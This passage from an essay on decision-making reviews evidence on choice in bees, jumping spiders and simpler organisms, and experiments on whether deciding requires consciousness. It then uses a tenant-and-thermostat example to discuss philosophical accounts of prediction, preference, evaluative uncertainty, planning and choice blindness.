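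In the same study, bees did less well when the experimenters weakened the evidence, but they still performed better than chance. They also learned to prefer a colour that brought a reward only 66% of the time. Stored values could explain such preferences, which a system that responded to a single cue by a fixed rule couldn't learn.

*Inferential reasoning abilities in wild-caught bumblebees* tested whether bees can work out where food is by elimination. Bumblebees saw three paper strips and learned that one of two particular strips, such as the left and middle ones, held a reward. After finding one of these two empty, they could choose among all three. A bee that had only learned to avoid the empty strip would choose the other two equally often. The 30 bees instead tended to choose the other strip of the pair, as expected if they had inferred that it held the reward.

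A bee that just moved to the nearest strip would get the same result when the empty strip was at one end of the row, but not when it was in the middle. If the bees were inferring, they formed a belief about a strip they hadn't examined, and that belief went beyond what they were perceiving at the time.

### Spiders that choose a route in advance

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* hunt other spiders, often by a roundabout route that takes them out of sight of their prey. In 1997, Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson tested whether *Portia* chooses such a route before setting out. *Scene analysis in the natural environment* describes a test of this kind, with prey in one of two trays, each of which the spider could reach only by climbing a bent metal rod. The spider started on a pedestal, where it could see both rods, and had to climb down to the floor before reaching either.

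The spider scanned the scene repeatedly before moving. It then climbed down and walked to the rod that led to the prey, even if it first had to walk in the opposite direction. From the floor, it could no longer see the prey. A chick that just runs towards food would fail this test, as Hershberger's chicks failed the one with the retreating cup.

Later experiments controlled for other simple explanations. *Arthropod Intelligence?* describes one in which the wrong route led to dead leaves about as big as the prey, so the spiders weren't just heading for any object of the right size. Water around the apparatus discouraged them from taking a shortcut. According to *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention*, all 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders tested on two-route tasks chose the correct route more often than chance. The spiders couldn't see or smell the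 prey from the base, so they must have retained something from their inspection.

The spiders may have remembered something quite simple. A spider could visually trace the supporting rod from the prey to the ground, and would then only have to remember that spot and walk to it. It would ignore the wrong rod because nothing connected that rod to the prey. On this explanation, the spider searches the scene by eye, much as Brooks's robots used the world as its own model, and doesn't need an internal map of both routes.

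*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that researchers should let what they know about a species affect which explanation they start from, rather than automatically favouring the simplest one. Jumping spiders have unusually large brain regions for learning and memory, good eyesight and varied prey, so complex abilities are less surprising in them than in most spiders. This makes planning a more plausible explanation of the detours, but a spider may still just be following the rod with its eyes.

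Even on that simpler explanation, the spider finds out which of two routes leads to the prey before it takes either, and uses what it saw to guide its later movements. This is closer to filling in the cells of a decision table than anything the experiments show in the bacterium, the slime mould or the pea. But unlike the rats that stopped pressing for unwanted food, the spiders were not tested on whether they would revise their choice when the value of the result changed.

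### Organisms and capacities

| Organism | Representation | Belief | Evaluation | Options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | Whether a chemical's concentration is rising | None separate from the response | Built in: rising is good | Runs or tumbles, with no sign of predicting the result |
| *Stentor* | Irritation | Past stimulation affects its response, but there is no evidence of a separate belief | No evidence that it compares responses | Has several responses, usually in a certain order |
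| Slime mould | Food and light | Earlier finds guide it, though it may still be touching them | Ranks foods transitively, but preferences shift with an added option | Explores two routes, then favours one |
| Pea plant | Nutrients and light | Learned expectations reported but not replicated | Response to risk varies with nutrient level, perhaps as a by-product of growth | Divides its roots between pots, with no sign of predicting the result |
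| *C. elegans* | Bacteria and odours | Experience changes its choices, but there is no evidence of a separate belief | Consistent for some foods, circular for some odours | Divides its time between foods, with no sign of predicting the result |
| Bees | Colours, patterns and places | Good evidence of learning, some evidence of inference, disputed evidence of judging certainty | Learn which colours pay best | Can decline a difficult choice |
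| *Portia* | Prey and routes, including prey out of sight | Retains which route leads to prey | Prefers prey to leaves | Selects a route before setting out |

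## Whether the capacities require consciousness

We don't know whether a honey bee that declines a difficult choice is conscious of being unsure. Bradley can still say that the bee makes a decision, because the judgements on the list don't have to be conscious. Saying that they don't have to be conscious could mean that some system could make decisions without consciousness, or that people sometimes do. The thermostat is relevant only to the first claim, while experiments on people mainly show how people work.

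Consciousness also has more than one meaning. *The value of consciousness* (Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues, 2025) discusses phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like to whoever has it. Experimenters usually test whether someone is aware of a particular thing, such as a symbol on a screen. A person can be unaware of the symbol but still conscious of the task and the money they have just won, so these experiments don't test whether people can decide with no consciousness at all.

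### Testing for awareness

To show that people can use information unconsciously, an experimenter has to show that the information affects what they do and that they aren't aware of it. The lack of awareness is harder to establish, because people who say they saw nothing may have had a glimpse they didn't trust enough to mention. Making them guess what they saw would reveal such glimpses, but *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* points out that a correct guess might also come from unconscious knowledge. If so, the guessing test reveals little about awareness, whether people pass or fail.

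Choosing participants by their test scores creates another problem. In *Regressive research*, Shanks (2016) attributes it to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme on a second test. Suppose everyone in an experiment can tell two hidden symbols apart 60% of the time, and each takes a 40-trial test. About 13% of them will score 20 or lower through bad luck. If the experimenter keeps only these people as the unaware group, they will seem to learn without awareness, although they can see the symbols as well as everyone else.

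Making the symbols fainter doesn't necessarily help. *Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning* (Reber, Samimizad and Mormann, 2018) says that a symbol must be weak enough to escape awareness but strong enough to affect behaviour. An ordinary screen can adjust how long a symbol appears only in steps of about 17 milliseconds, so a person might be aware of most symbols at 50 milliseconds but not affected by them, even unconsciously, at 33.

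### Seeing without awareness

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex can respond to things in a part of their visual field where they report seeing nothing, an ability called blindsight. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes early experiments in which Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues asked a patient, DB, to guess where a light had flashed. DB's eye movements matched the light's position only weakly, but he could point to it quite accurately, especially when it was large. DB could also tell an X from an O well above chance.

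*Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* notes that patients with blindsight might simply be cautious about saying they see something. Suppose a flash raises activity in a patient's visual system by one standard deviation of its random variation. If the patient says "yes" only when the activity exceeds a level that random variation alone would exceed 1% of the time, they will report about 9% of the flashes. But if they have to say which of two moments contained a flash, they will be right about 76% of the time.

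Researchers can correct for caution with a measure of sensitivity called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

Here z converts each rate into standard deviations, and a d′ of 0 means the person can't tell the cases apart. The cautious patient has a d′ of −1.33 − (−2.33) = 1, and a less cautious patient with the same vision would also score 1. *The nature of blindsight* reports that even after such corrections, patients are more sensitive when they choose between two alternatives than when they say whether anything is there. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same difference in two macaques with damage on one side of the brain, but not when they showed faint targets on the monkeys' unaffected side. So caution doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

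Blindsight patients may still have some conscious vision. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, reproduced the usual signs of blindsight in a patient, GR, but concluded from a further experiment that GR's vision was conscious, though severely degraded. This may be true of only some patients.

Another patient, GY, could correctly report what a stimulus in the blind area showed, but performed at chance when asked to give the opposite answer, such as "right" for an arrow pointing left. GY's vision there resembles the first kind of representation in Sterelny's distinction between those tied to one response and those that can guide many. If this vision is unconscious, it supplies Bradley's first capacity, telling states apart, but not in a form that GY can adapt to the task.

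### Learning from unseen cues

Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (2008) that people can use cues they don't see to learn when to take a risk. They flashed an abstract symbol for 33 or 50 milliseconds, masked by a patterned image before and after it. The participant then chose between a safe response, which brought nothing, and a risky one, which won £1, lost £1 or brought nothing, depending on the symbol. The experimenters told the 20 participants to follow their intuition.

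By the end, the participants were choosing correctly 63% of the time. They won £7.50 on average, whereas guessing would have won them nothing. When they saw the symbols unmasked, they didn't recognise them, but liked the winning symbols more than the losing ones. Activity in the striatum also matched the values calculated from each participant's cues, choices and winnings by a program that uses stored values.

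To test for awareness, Pessiglione and colleagues showed participants two masked symbols in succession and asked whether they noticed a difference. They were right 48% of the time, about what we would expect from guessing. But this test was less sensitive than it seems. Suppose glimpses allowed people to identify which of two symbols was behind the mask 63% of the time. They would judge correctly whether two symbols matched if they identified both correctly or both wrongly, which has a probability of

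0.63² + 0.37² ≈ 0.53.

The group's 48% had a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the result counts against a true rate of 53% but doesn't firmly exclude it. Seeing even a little might make a large difference in the task. The experimenters excluded two other people who could describe parts of the symbols and had won unusually large amounts.

*Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning* (Mastropasqua and Turatto, 2015) also reported learning from unseen cues, but only when people attended to the place where the cue appeared. Later experiments have mostly found no such learning. Reber and colleagues tested 29 people with symbols at four levels of visibility and estimated how much people would learn with no awareness of the symbols. They found no evidence of learning without awareness, even though they raised the stakes from €0.20 to €1 a trial as the symbols became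 harder to see.

*Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans* (Skora, Yeomans and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments. One was a more sensitive version of the 2008 task. The other hid the cues by a different method, which let the cue, action and outcome overlap in time, and replaced money with a more basic kind of reward. Both produced evidence that people had not learned.

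In Skora, Livermore and colleagues' *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* (2022), 27 people had an average d′ of 0.07 on trials without awareness, compared with the 0.7 expected from the 2008 results. This score was nearly four times as probable if they had learned nothing as if they had learned about as much as expected. Their hearts slowed more after a loss than after a win when they had seen the cue, but not when they hadn't, so their bodies didn't seem to have learned the cues' values either. FORRT's online record of replications lists another failed attempt in 2023, under the entry *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*.

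These results make the original finding doubtful, but they depend on a strict definition of unawareness. In the 2022 experiment, participants judged after each trial whether the hidden symbol was symmetrical. If they were right and had any confidence, even a hunch, the experimenters counted them as aware and excluded the trial. Someone who thinks hunches can come from unconscious perception could object that this rule removes the trials on which unconscious perception worked best.

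### Acting on what one has already learned

People seem to need awareness of a cue to act on it, even after they have learned what it means. *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding* (Skora, Scott and Jocham, 2024) reports that people learned the task easily when they could see the symbols, with an average d′ of 2.90, but could no longer respond correctly when the experimenters masked the same symbols.

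Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, tested whether the same is true of habits. Over 400 trials, participants learned to take or pass each of four visible symbols, depending on which ice cream it stood for and which ice cream was currently worth points. The experimenters then changed which ice creams earned points, so that the trained response was still right for some symbols and wrong for others. The results for the 75 people in the final analysis were as follows:

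| Correct response | Trained response | Correct when visible | Correct when masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take | Take | 86% | 46% |
| Take | Pass | 54% | 44% |
| Pass | Pass | 86% | 56% |
| Pass | Take | 67% | 56% |

With visible symbols, people did much worse when they had to go against their training. With masked symbols, their training made no reliable difference, and they passed slightly more often than they took. This is surprising because people often describe habits as unconscious, but someone can be aware of a cue without thinking about their response, as when a driver sees a red light and brakes while talking to a passenger.

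Unseen cues can affect how hard people try. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* describes an experiment in which people knew that a stronger grip would win them more of the money on offer. They gripped harder when an image they were unaware of showed a larger sum. They already knew what to do and why, so the image only had to influence how hard they gripped.

### Choosing well before knowing why

In the Iowa gambling task, a person draws 100 cards from four decks. *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* gives the usual payoffs. Each card pays $100 in decks A and B and $50 in decks C and D, but some cards also carry losses. Ten cards from A or B bring $1,000 in gains and $1,250 in losses, while ten from C or D bring $500 in gains and $250 in losses, so the decks that seem better at first are worse in the long run.

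In 1997, Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported that people in a card game began to prefer the good decks before they could explain why. Their skin also showed signs of stress when they considered a bad deck. Bechara's colleague Antonio Damasio proposed that bodily signals like these, which he called somatic markers, help guide decisions.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland argued in 2004 that Bechara's questions were too vague to reveal what people knew. According to *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, the original experimenters asked open-ended questions about what people knew and felt about the game. Maia and McClelland instead asked people to rate each deck, give reasons, and estimate its average result and the number of losses in ten cards. They found that people who were choosing well could generally report enough to justify their choices.

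Someone may know that deck C has been better so far without being able to explain how the game works, and this knowledge is enough to choose C. People's answers to the new questions don't prove that such knowledge caused their choices, since bodily signals might have guided both the choices and the answers. But the answers remove the main reason for thinking that people chose well without knowing which decks were good. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* adds that Damasio's hypothesis doesn't require somatic markers to be unconscious or to replace reasoning, so it could survive this criticism.

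### Weighing many attributes

Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues claimed in 2006 that people make some complex decisions better when they aren't consciously thinking about them. Participants read about four imaginary cars. In the complex version, each car had 12 attributes. The best car had nine good attributes and the worst had three. Some participants then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others solved anagrams. Those who solved anagrams chose the best car more often, although conscious thought worked better when each car had only four attributes.

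Later results were mixed, partly because many experiments were small. Suppose half of the people in each of two groups would choose the best car, however they spent the four minutes. With 20 people in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so large differences will often appear by chance. With 200 in each group, the standard error is 5 points. In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested 399 people under the conditions that supporters considered best for producing the effect, and found no advantage for distraction. They also combined the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis, and found that only studies with too few participants to be reliable had reported an advantage.

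In the same year, *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect*, by Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks, found no significant benefit for medical decisions. Some positive results have appeared since. *Not Merely Experiential* reports that distracted people judged potential roommates better but didn't make better final choices. *A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect* (Steindorf, Rummel and Boywitt, 2021) found the effect in two of three experiments with 822 people in total.

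Even a reliable advantage for distraction wouldn't show that people weigh attributes unconsciously. They read the attributes consciously and might form an impression of each car as they go. Solving anagrams could then help by stopping them from talking themselves out of a good first impression.

### Whether evaluation depends on feeling

Evaluation may be harder to separate from consciousness than perception is, since how an outcome feels seems to be what makes it good or bad for someone. Dickinson and Balleine propose in *Pleasures of the Brain* that animals learn what outcomes are worth to them through felt pleasure and displeasure.

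The idea began with a holiday in Sicily, where Dickinson ate watermelon for the first time and enjoyed it. That evening he drank too much red wine and was sick. A couple of days later he was thirsty and went back for more watermelon, but found it disgusting. He had acquired an aversion to the taste without knowing it, and had still wanted watermelon until he tasted it again.

Dickinson and Balleine repeated this experience with thirsty rats, which learned to press a lever for sugar water and then received a mild toxin that made them ill. When the rats could press the lever again, it no longer delivered sugar water, but they pressed as much as if they had never been ill. Rats that had first tasted the sugar water again in a separate cage didn't try to get more.

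On Dickinson and Balleine's account, an animal has a reflex system, which produces the aversion, and a cognitive system, which represents goals and how to reach them. The aversion does not directly change the value of a goal. But when the animal tastes the sugar water, it experiences the taste and nausea together, and this lowers the value the cognitive system gives to sugar water.

Functionalists, who hold that what matters about a mental state is what it does, can reply that any signal with the same role would work as well. Suppose a robot values sugar water at 10. It has a sickness sensor that produces a signal *h* only when the robot tastes something it has learned to reject, and it updates the value of sugar water by the rule for stored values, with *h* in place of the reward. If *h* is −10 and the learning rate is 1, one taste changes the value from 10 to −10. The robot will keep pressing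 the lever until it tastes sugar water again, as the rats did, and the rule doesn't require the signal to feel like anything. Dickinson and Balleine raise a similar objection, asking why the body's signals couldn't act directly on behaviour. Their answer gives a good reason for some connection between the two systems but doesn't show that the connection must be conscious.

Some functionalists would go further and say that any signal that played the whole role of nausea would be nausea, including the feeling. On that view, a sufficiently similar robot would be conscious without its designer having to add consciousness as an extra part.

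Even on Dickinson and Balleine's theory, making a decision may not require feeling. Moncoucy and colleagues quote a statement of the theory according to which a goal's value starts from experience but is afterwards free of feeling. An animal would then need feelings to set the values of its goals, but not to use those values in decisions. They doubt this part of the theory.

One piece of evidence suggests that a reward can affect behaviour without causing a noticeable feeling. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* mentions that former opioid addicts pressed a lever for doses of morphine that they said were too small to feel. As with blindsight, though, they may have had slight feelings they didn't report.

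Moncoucy and colleagues argue that feeling matters by citing pain asymbolia, a condition in which people can sense an injury but don't mind it and may not protect themselves. Sensing damage is evidently not enough to make someone care about it. But the condition usually results from damage to the brain's processing of emotional signals, so it may remove the signal that guides behaviour as well as the unpleasant feeling. They accept that unconscious systems could in principle signal value. They also argue that people seek some experiences for their own sake, such as the thrill of a bungee jump, and that we can't fully explain this without mentioning how the experience feels. This is plausible, but it concerns what some agents value, and an agent could rank room temperatures without valuing any experience.

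### From people to other systems

Even if people can't learn from masked cues, learning may not require consciousness. A mask that prevents awareness of a symbol may also keep information about it from reaching the parts of the brain that connect the symbol with an action and an outcome. Skora and colleagues suggest that such learning and conscious access both depend on long-range connections between brain areas. If so, learning might fail because these connections fail, rather than because the person isn't conscious of the symbol.

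A machine can have the connections without sharing anything else with a human brain. The stored-value program that Pessiglione and colleagues used to model their participants receives each symbol's identity directly, so it easily learns which symbols to risk money on. Unless the program is conscious, this task doesn't require consciousness. Moncoucy and colleagues think thermostats and large language models are unlikely to be conscious, because they assume that consciousness involves a system being sensitive to its own sensations and caring about them. Someone with a different theory of consciousness might disagree, and the experiments with masked symbols can't settle the question.

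The human results may be more informative about animals. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have proposed that a kind of flexible learning, in which an animal learns about new combinations of features and then builds on what it has learned, is a sign of consciousness. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* reports that no experiment has convincingly shown that people can learn this way from stimuli they are unaware of. It also mentions simple conditioning in rats with severed spinal cords, so not all learning is a good sign of consciousness. If people can learn flexibly only when they are conscious, flexible learning in a monkey is some evidence that the monkey is conscious, because its brain is similar to ours. It is weaker evidence in a bee, and weaker still in a program, because the program's designer can explain its success line by line.

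## What deliberate human decisions add

A tenant comes home on a winter evening to a room at 18 degrees. A thermostat set to 20 would already have turned the heater on, but this flat has only a switch. A friend may visit later. Fuel is expensive, and the tenant would be warm enough alone in a jumper. Suppose the tenant gives the visit a probability of 0.4 and values the outcomes like this:

| | Friend comes (0.4) | Nobody comes (0.6) | Expected utility |
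|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the room now | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Leave the heating off | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Wear a jumper, and heat the room if the friend calls | 6 | 5 | 5.4 |

At first the tenant thinks of only the first two options, and heating now wins by 5 to 3; the third comes to mind later. Deciding carefully here takes several abilities that a thermostat lacks. These abilities are separate, so someone can, for example, foresee the visit clearly without ever questioning how much a warm room matters.

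### Reflecting forwards and back

Unlike the thermostat, which responds only to the room's current temperature, the tenant can also respond to the possibility of a visit. In the draft of *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley writes that people can reflect on how things would be if some possibility came true or if they acted in a certain way. They can also reflect on the results of their past actions, and so better understand the world and their effect on it.

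The 6 in the table comes from the tenant's memory that the room took an hour to warm up the last time the friend came. A controller with stored values could also learn from that evening, but it would keep only a lower number for heating late. The tenant can ask why the room took so long. If a window was open, heating late should normally work better than it did then, and the 6 should perhaps be a 7. To conclude this, the tenant has to work out what would have happened with the window shut, which isn't in a record of what did happen.

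### Predicting and deciding

The tenant treats the possible visit as a reason to heat the room. Suppose the tenant has heated the room on nine of the last ten evenings. This is good evidence that they will heat it tonight, but it isn't a reason for them to do so.

*Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026), a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, distinguishes evidence, which bears on whether you will do something, from reasons for acting, which bear on whether to do it. A player might expect to lose a match because the opponent is better, or because the player has decided to lose on purpose. The player expects the same result in both cases, but only the second involves a decision.

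A prediction, however certain, can't take the place of a decision. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who put a chip in your brain and tell you that it will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go. But to walk intentionally, you still have to decide to walk, and you will do so because of something you think counts in favour of it.

Hieronymi thinks it can make sense to decide about something while regarding it as certain. She disagrees with some philosophers who, following Kant, have concluded that it can't, and that prediction and decision belong to separate "standpoints". Suppose a friend who knows you well tells you that you will adopt a particular child, and you believe it. You may not yet see the reasons as your friend expects you to, so you still have a decision to make, and you can make it without doubting the prediction.

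A decision is pointless when the outcome doesn't depend on it, which is different from being certain of the outcome. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of developing a terminal illness whatever they do. They don't know whether they will get the illness, but deciding to avoid it would be pointless. McCarthy and Hayes's program could consider alternatives because it didn't yet know what it would do. If Hieronymi is right, the program doesn't need this ignorance, because it could correctly predict its own output and still have to choose it.

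People can also use predictions about themselves as reasons. Hieronymi discusses the philosopher Stephen White's example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later. If he reveals it now to impress people, on the grounds that he would have told them eventually, he is using his weakness as an excuse. But if he reveals it now because revealing it later would harm the friend more, he may be making the best of a bad situation. Hieronymi thinks that when people plan around their own failings, the reasons they would act on if they could trust themselves should still constrain them.

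A thermostat doesn't predict when the heater will come on or decide that it should come on in the cold. An engineer can make that prediction, and whoever installed the thermostat made that decision.

### Preferences as judgements

Having compared the first two options, the tenant prefers to heat the room. Many economists would define this preference by what the tenant chooses, or is disposed to choose. Bradley thinks a preference is both a judgement that one option is better than another, all things considered, and a disposition to choose that option. The thermostat has at most the disposition. The judgement explains why preferences can be inconsistent, which a mere disposition, such as sugar's tendency to dissolve in water, can't be.

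Bradley also distinguishes an observer's use of probabilities and utilities from a decision maker's. An observer might explain an animal's choices by saying that it prefers food that is fit to eat, although the animal only distinguishes green food from red. A decision maker uses these numbers to form a view of the world. When the tenant gives the visit a probability of 0.4, the tenant is making a judgement about the friend, not describing their own mind. An observer can therefore describe a thermostat with utilities even if the thermostat makes no judgements.

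Thoma (2019), in *Judgementalism about normative decision theory*, takes Bradley to hold that these judgements are the only attitudes a rational choice must fit, but argues that there are others. Someone buying a boat has to judge which features matter before comparing the boats. If they care about the price but leave it out, their choice may be irrational even though it matches their comparison.

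The buyer's attitudes to features also differ from their preferences between prospects. Suppose the buyer likes mahogany but can't afford it. They might judge "I own a mahogany boat" to be a bad prospect, since it would probably mean they had bankrupted themselves or bought a leaky boat. They could still count the mahogany in favour of any particular boat. According to Thoma, someone who likes everything about one boat and dislikes everything about another should choose the one they like, even if they have never compared the two or have judged the other better.

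Thoma therefore proposes that a person's preference is what they would judge best if they reasoned correctly from their own reasons. If the tenant forgets about the friend, the table has only its "nobody comes" column, and leaving the heating off beats heating now by 5 to 3. The tenant then prefers to leave it off on Bradley's account, but on Thoma's the tenant still prefers to heat the room and has made a mistake. Thoma's account fits the way people talk after such an oversight, but it means that nobody can be sure what they prefer just from what they have concluded.

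Thoma also finds a tension between Bradley's claim that judgements needn't be conscious and his use of decision theory to guide people working out what to do, since people can reason only from judgements they are aware of. Bradley could reply that people can make decisions using unconscious judgements but need conscious ones to follow advice. But that reply would weaken the case for treating preferences as judgements throughout the theory.

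### Revising the standard of value

The tenant can question the values in the table, while a thermostat relies on someone else to change its setting. Suppose the tenant decides that being a perfect host matters less than it seemed, and raises the value of a cold evening with the friend from 0 to 6. Leaving the heating off then scores 5.4, which is better than heating now, even though nothing about the room or the friend has changed.

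You might know everything about a Porsche and a Ferrari and still be unsure whether speed matters more than comfort. Bradley calls this evaluative uncertainty. One explanation is that you are uncertain about your own tastes. Bradley doubts that this covers every case, since people choosing between the violin and fencing will learn to appreciate whichever they take up. Their tastes will partly result from the decision, so they can't just discover them beforehand. You might instead be uncertain about which things are really good, or your uncertainty might not reduce to uncertainty about facts.

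On Bradley's view, consistent values can still be open to criticism. For example, someone who thinks cassoulet is the greatest of pleasures may not have tried enough grilled sea bass. Rats can also change how much they value something, but the rats in Dickinson and Balleine's experiments had to taste the sugar water again before they stopped wanting it. The tenant can revise a value by thinking about it, perhaps after a friend points out that nobody else minds wearing a jumper.

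### Asking how sure one is

The tenant can also ask how likely the choice is to be right, which is different from how likely the friend is to come. The tenant could be certain that the friend will come and still be unsure which option is better.

De Martino (2013) and colleagues studied this kind of confidence with food. The 20 volunteers, whose number comes from Health Imaging's *fmri reveals brains seat confidence when decision making*, said how much they would pay for various snacks. They also chose between pairs of snacks and, as Fleming and De Martino, in *Metacognition and Confidence in Value-Based Choice*, explain, rated their confidence in each choice. Nobody else can say which snack a person ought to prefer, so the experimenters judged accuracy by whether the choices agreed with the person's own bids. In simplified form, they fitted the curve

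P(choose right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(V_right − V_left))),

where V is the bid for each snack and a higher *b* means that choices follow the bids more closely. If *b* is 4 per pound, for example, a person will choose the snack they value more 88% of the time when their bids differ by 50p, but only 60% of the time when they differ by 10p.

Some people's confidence matched their accuracy better than others', and the strength of the connection between two regions at the front of the brain predicted how well it matched. One of these regions, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, was also more active when people were more confident.

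Later work complicates the account of the brain. *Confidence modulates exploration and exploitation in value-based learning* suggests that the activity may mainly reflect confidence in the value of the chosen snack. *Neural and computational underpinnings of biased confidence in human reinforcement learning* considers whether such activity instead encodes the values from which people derive their confidence. In *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Shapiro and Grafton (2020) offered 28 people money combined with painful shocks. Activity in the region tracked an offer's value while people considered it, and confidence once they committed to a choice. But the study calculated confidence from the offer's value, assuming that very good and very bad offers are both easy to decide about.

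Confidence can also mislead. *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* reports that the prospect of winning money makes people more confident and the prospect of losing it makes them less confident, even when they perform equally well. Confidence is still useful to the tenant, who might reasonably think longer about a choice between 5.4 and 5 than about one between 5 and 3.

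An engineer could give a heating controller something similar. The controller that estimates the temperature already tracks how uncertain its estimate is. If it also had noisy estimates of the value of warmth and fuel, it could calculate the chance that it had ranked its options wrongly and ask the owner when that chance was high.

### Looking further, and when to stop

The tenant finds the best option in the table only by continuing to look after finding an acceptable one. To keep looking, people need some sense that they may have missed something. Bradley's term for knowing that there may be relevant possibilities you haven't thought of is "conscious unawareness". A thermostat's options don't include putting on a jumper, and it can't suspect that its list is incomplete.

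The tenant also has to stop deliberating at some point. Suppose another five minutes of thought has a 0.1 probability of producing an option worth 2 more than the best so far, and the time is worth 0.5. The expected gain is 0.2, which is less than the time is worth, so the tenant should stop. These numbers are guesses, and working them out carefully would take time too. Pollock therefore asks what agents should do given their actual cognitive limitations, rather than what an ideal agent would do.

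People who stop deliberating always leave something unconsidered. Millgram, in a review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, gives the example of people waiting in a pizza restaurant until the trains are running again. Waiting there is a good idea unless the music is unbearable, the pizza might make them ill, or they would have to talk to the other customers. They can always think of another condition to check, however many they have already checked.

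### Keeping to a plan

The tenant's decision to wear a jumper affects what they do for the rest of the evening. In the essays collected in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), Michael Bratman argues that plans make special demands on people. According to Millgram's review, Bratman thinks people should keep a plan unless they have a special reason to abandon it, and fill in its details when the time comes. Their plans should also fit their beliefs and be possible to carry out together. The tenant, for instance, needs to keep the phone on and shouldn't also plan to spend the evening at the cinema.

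Plans save effort by removing options from consideration. Millgram imagines a student, Timna, who plans to study for two hours and so doesn't have to think about films, the gym or an extra shift at work. The thermostat's two limits have a slightly similar effect, because they keep the heater on until the room reaches 21 degrees. But the thermostat has no plans to coordinate with the heating, and it can't respond to a guest's cancellation by turning the heater off early.

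Bratman originally defended planning on the grounds that people don't have time to constantly reconsider everything. If thinking again usually gains 0.2 and uses time worth 0.5, the tenant is better off with a policy of not reconsidering. But on some particular evening the tenant may know that thinking again would gain more than the time is worth, and sticking to the plan would then look like worshipping plans for their own sake.

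Bratman's later answer is that planning is part of how people govern their own lives, and that they care about governing themselves, which would give them a reason to respect a plan on each occasion. Millgram doubts that people care about self-government that much, since many take jobs that leave them subject to an employer's whims, and they rearrange their meetings by phone from one minute to the next. An army officer carrying out someone else's orders must also plan consistently, and it would be odd if inconsistent planning were irrational for one reason in the officer's case and for another in the tenant's. The earlier defence seems sufficient for most purposes, since it explains why limited agents should have plans and allows them to reconsider when they have good evidence that doing so will help.

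### Reasons for choices that people did not make

The tenant might explain that they put on a jumper to save fuel. Bradley's contrast between people and thermostats suggests that this reason is normally also a cause of the action. Experiments on choice blindness cast doubt on how well people know such causes.

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to swap in the other photograph. People pointed out the swap on only 13% of these trials, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). On most of the others, they gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

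*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a similar rate, 16.9%, in a computerised version in Singapore. People were more likely to notice later swaps when they had been more certain of their choice. The swaps also shifted their preferences towards the faces they believed they had chosen, for minutes but not for days or weeks. So a mistaken belief about one's own choice can briefly help to create the preference it was supposed to reflect.

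The detection rate depends heavily on the material and on how experimenters measure it. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% between sad ones, counting the swaps they mentioned afterwards. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents pointed out about 10% of swaps at the time, but the rate was over 50% when the experimenters asked afterwards.

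Grassi and colleagues suspected that people often notice a swap and say nothing. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong picture on 8 of 30 trials. Participants pointed out 56% of the swaps at once. The experimenters later explained the trick and asked them to identify the affected trials. Including these later answers, participants identified 92% of the swaps, with very few false alarms.

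30 of the 41 people had mentioned the changed pictures before anyone told them about the trick. This is evidence against the possibility that they only worked out the answers afterwards, by looking at each pair again and remembering which picture they had been asked to explain. Their pupils also widened more after a swap than after an ordinary trial, even when they didn't mention the swap at once. Wider pupils don't prove that someone is aware of a swap, but together with the spoken answers they make it likely that many people were.

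Ten people didn't point out any swaps during the experiment. Afterwards, nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing those pictures. These people may have been going along with what the experimenter seemed to want rather than misremembering their choice.

Grassi and colleagues show that the 13% is a rate of reporting, which may be well below the rate of noticing. Their result doesn't show that most of Johansson's participants noticed too. Those participants saw fewer swaps, done with real photographs and a convincing magic trick, so they had less reason to suspect anything.

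Either way, people can give a fluent reason for a choice they didn't make, so fluency is weak evidence that a reason caused a choice. But the experiments don't show that reasons never cause choices, because people were explaining why they chose the swapped face, which they hadn't chosen, and nobody tested what caused their original choice. We can test whether the expected visit affects the tenant's behavior more directly by changing the facts. If the friend cancels and the tenant stops listening for the phone, the expected visit was affecting the tenant's behavior, whatever the tenant says about it. A thermostat fails this kind of test because it would behave the same way if it were wired to an air conditioner.

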